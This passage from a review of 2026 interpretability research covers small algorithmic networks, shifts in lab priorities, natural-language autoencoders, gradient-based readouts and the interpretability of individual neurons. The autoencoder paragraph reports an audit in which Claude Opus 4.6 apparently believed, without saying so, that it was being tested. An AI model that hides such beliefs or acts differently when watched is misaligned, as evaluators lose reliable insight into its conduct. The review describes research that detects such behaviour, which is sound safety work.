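Complete accounts of trained networks remain rare even at very small sizes. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on algorithmic tasks at the Alignment Research Center. The largest that the group more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, and substantial effort has not produced a similar understanding of one with 432. Explaining these networks is a stricter test than explaining a circuit in a language model, because the goal is to account for everything the network does and not just the parts that matter for one behaviour.

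Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed for this kind of full understanding of large models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced in December that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and partial accounts have more pressing uses. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their text reveals less about why they acted. The team also investigates what a model was representing in particular cases of misbehaviour. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes as a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

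Some newer tools translate internal activity into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe a hidden vector in text and another to rebuild the vector from the description. The training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, but the descriptions became more informative as it went on. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed, without saying so, that it was being tested, and other methods corroborated this. An auditor can learn from such a description what a vector contains, but not how the model produced it or what later layers do with it.

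This newer work also uses gradients and LRP. The Jacobian lens reads out the concepts that a layer represents by averaging, over many positions, the gradients of later values with respect to the layer's activations. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noisy gradients at some positions degrade the average. Their version groups similar activations, gives little weight to groups that produce poor readouts, and uses LRP for the backward pass. It found the intermediate results in a model's reasoning more reliably, although they call the finding preliminary.

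*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition in InceptionV1, an early image classifier. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data. If Cammarata's working hypothesis holds for language models, researchers could attribute outputs to individual neurons and patch them directly, without first training a dictionary whose errors and merged features end up in the explanation. But interpretable neurons would not show which of several faithful circuits a network uses, because the two units in the spare-pathway example could each have a clear meaning.
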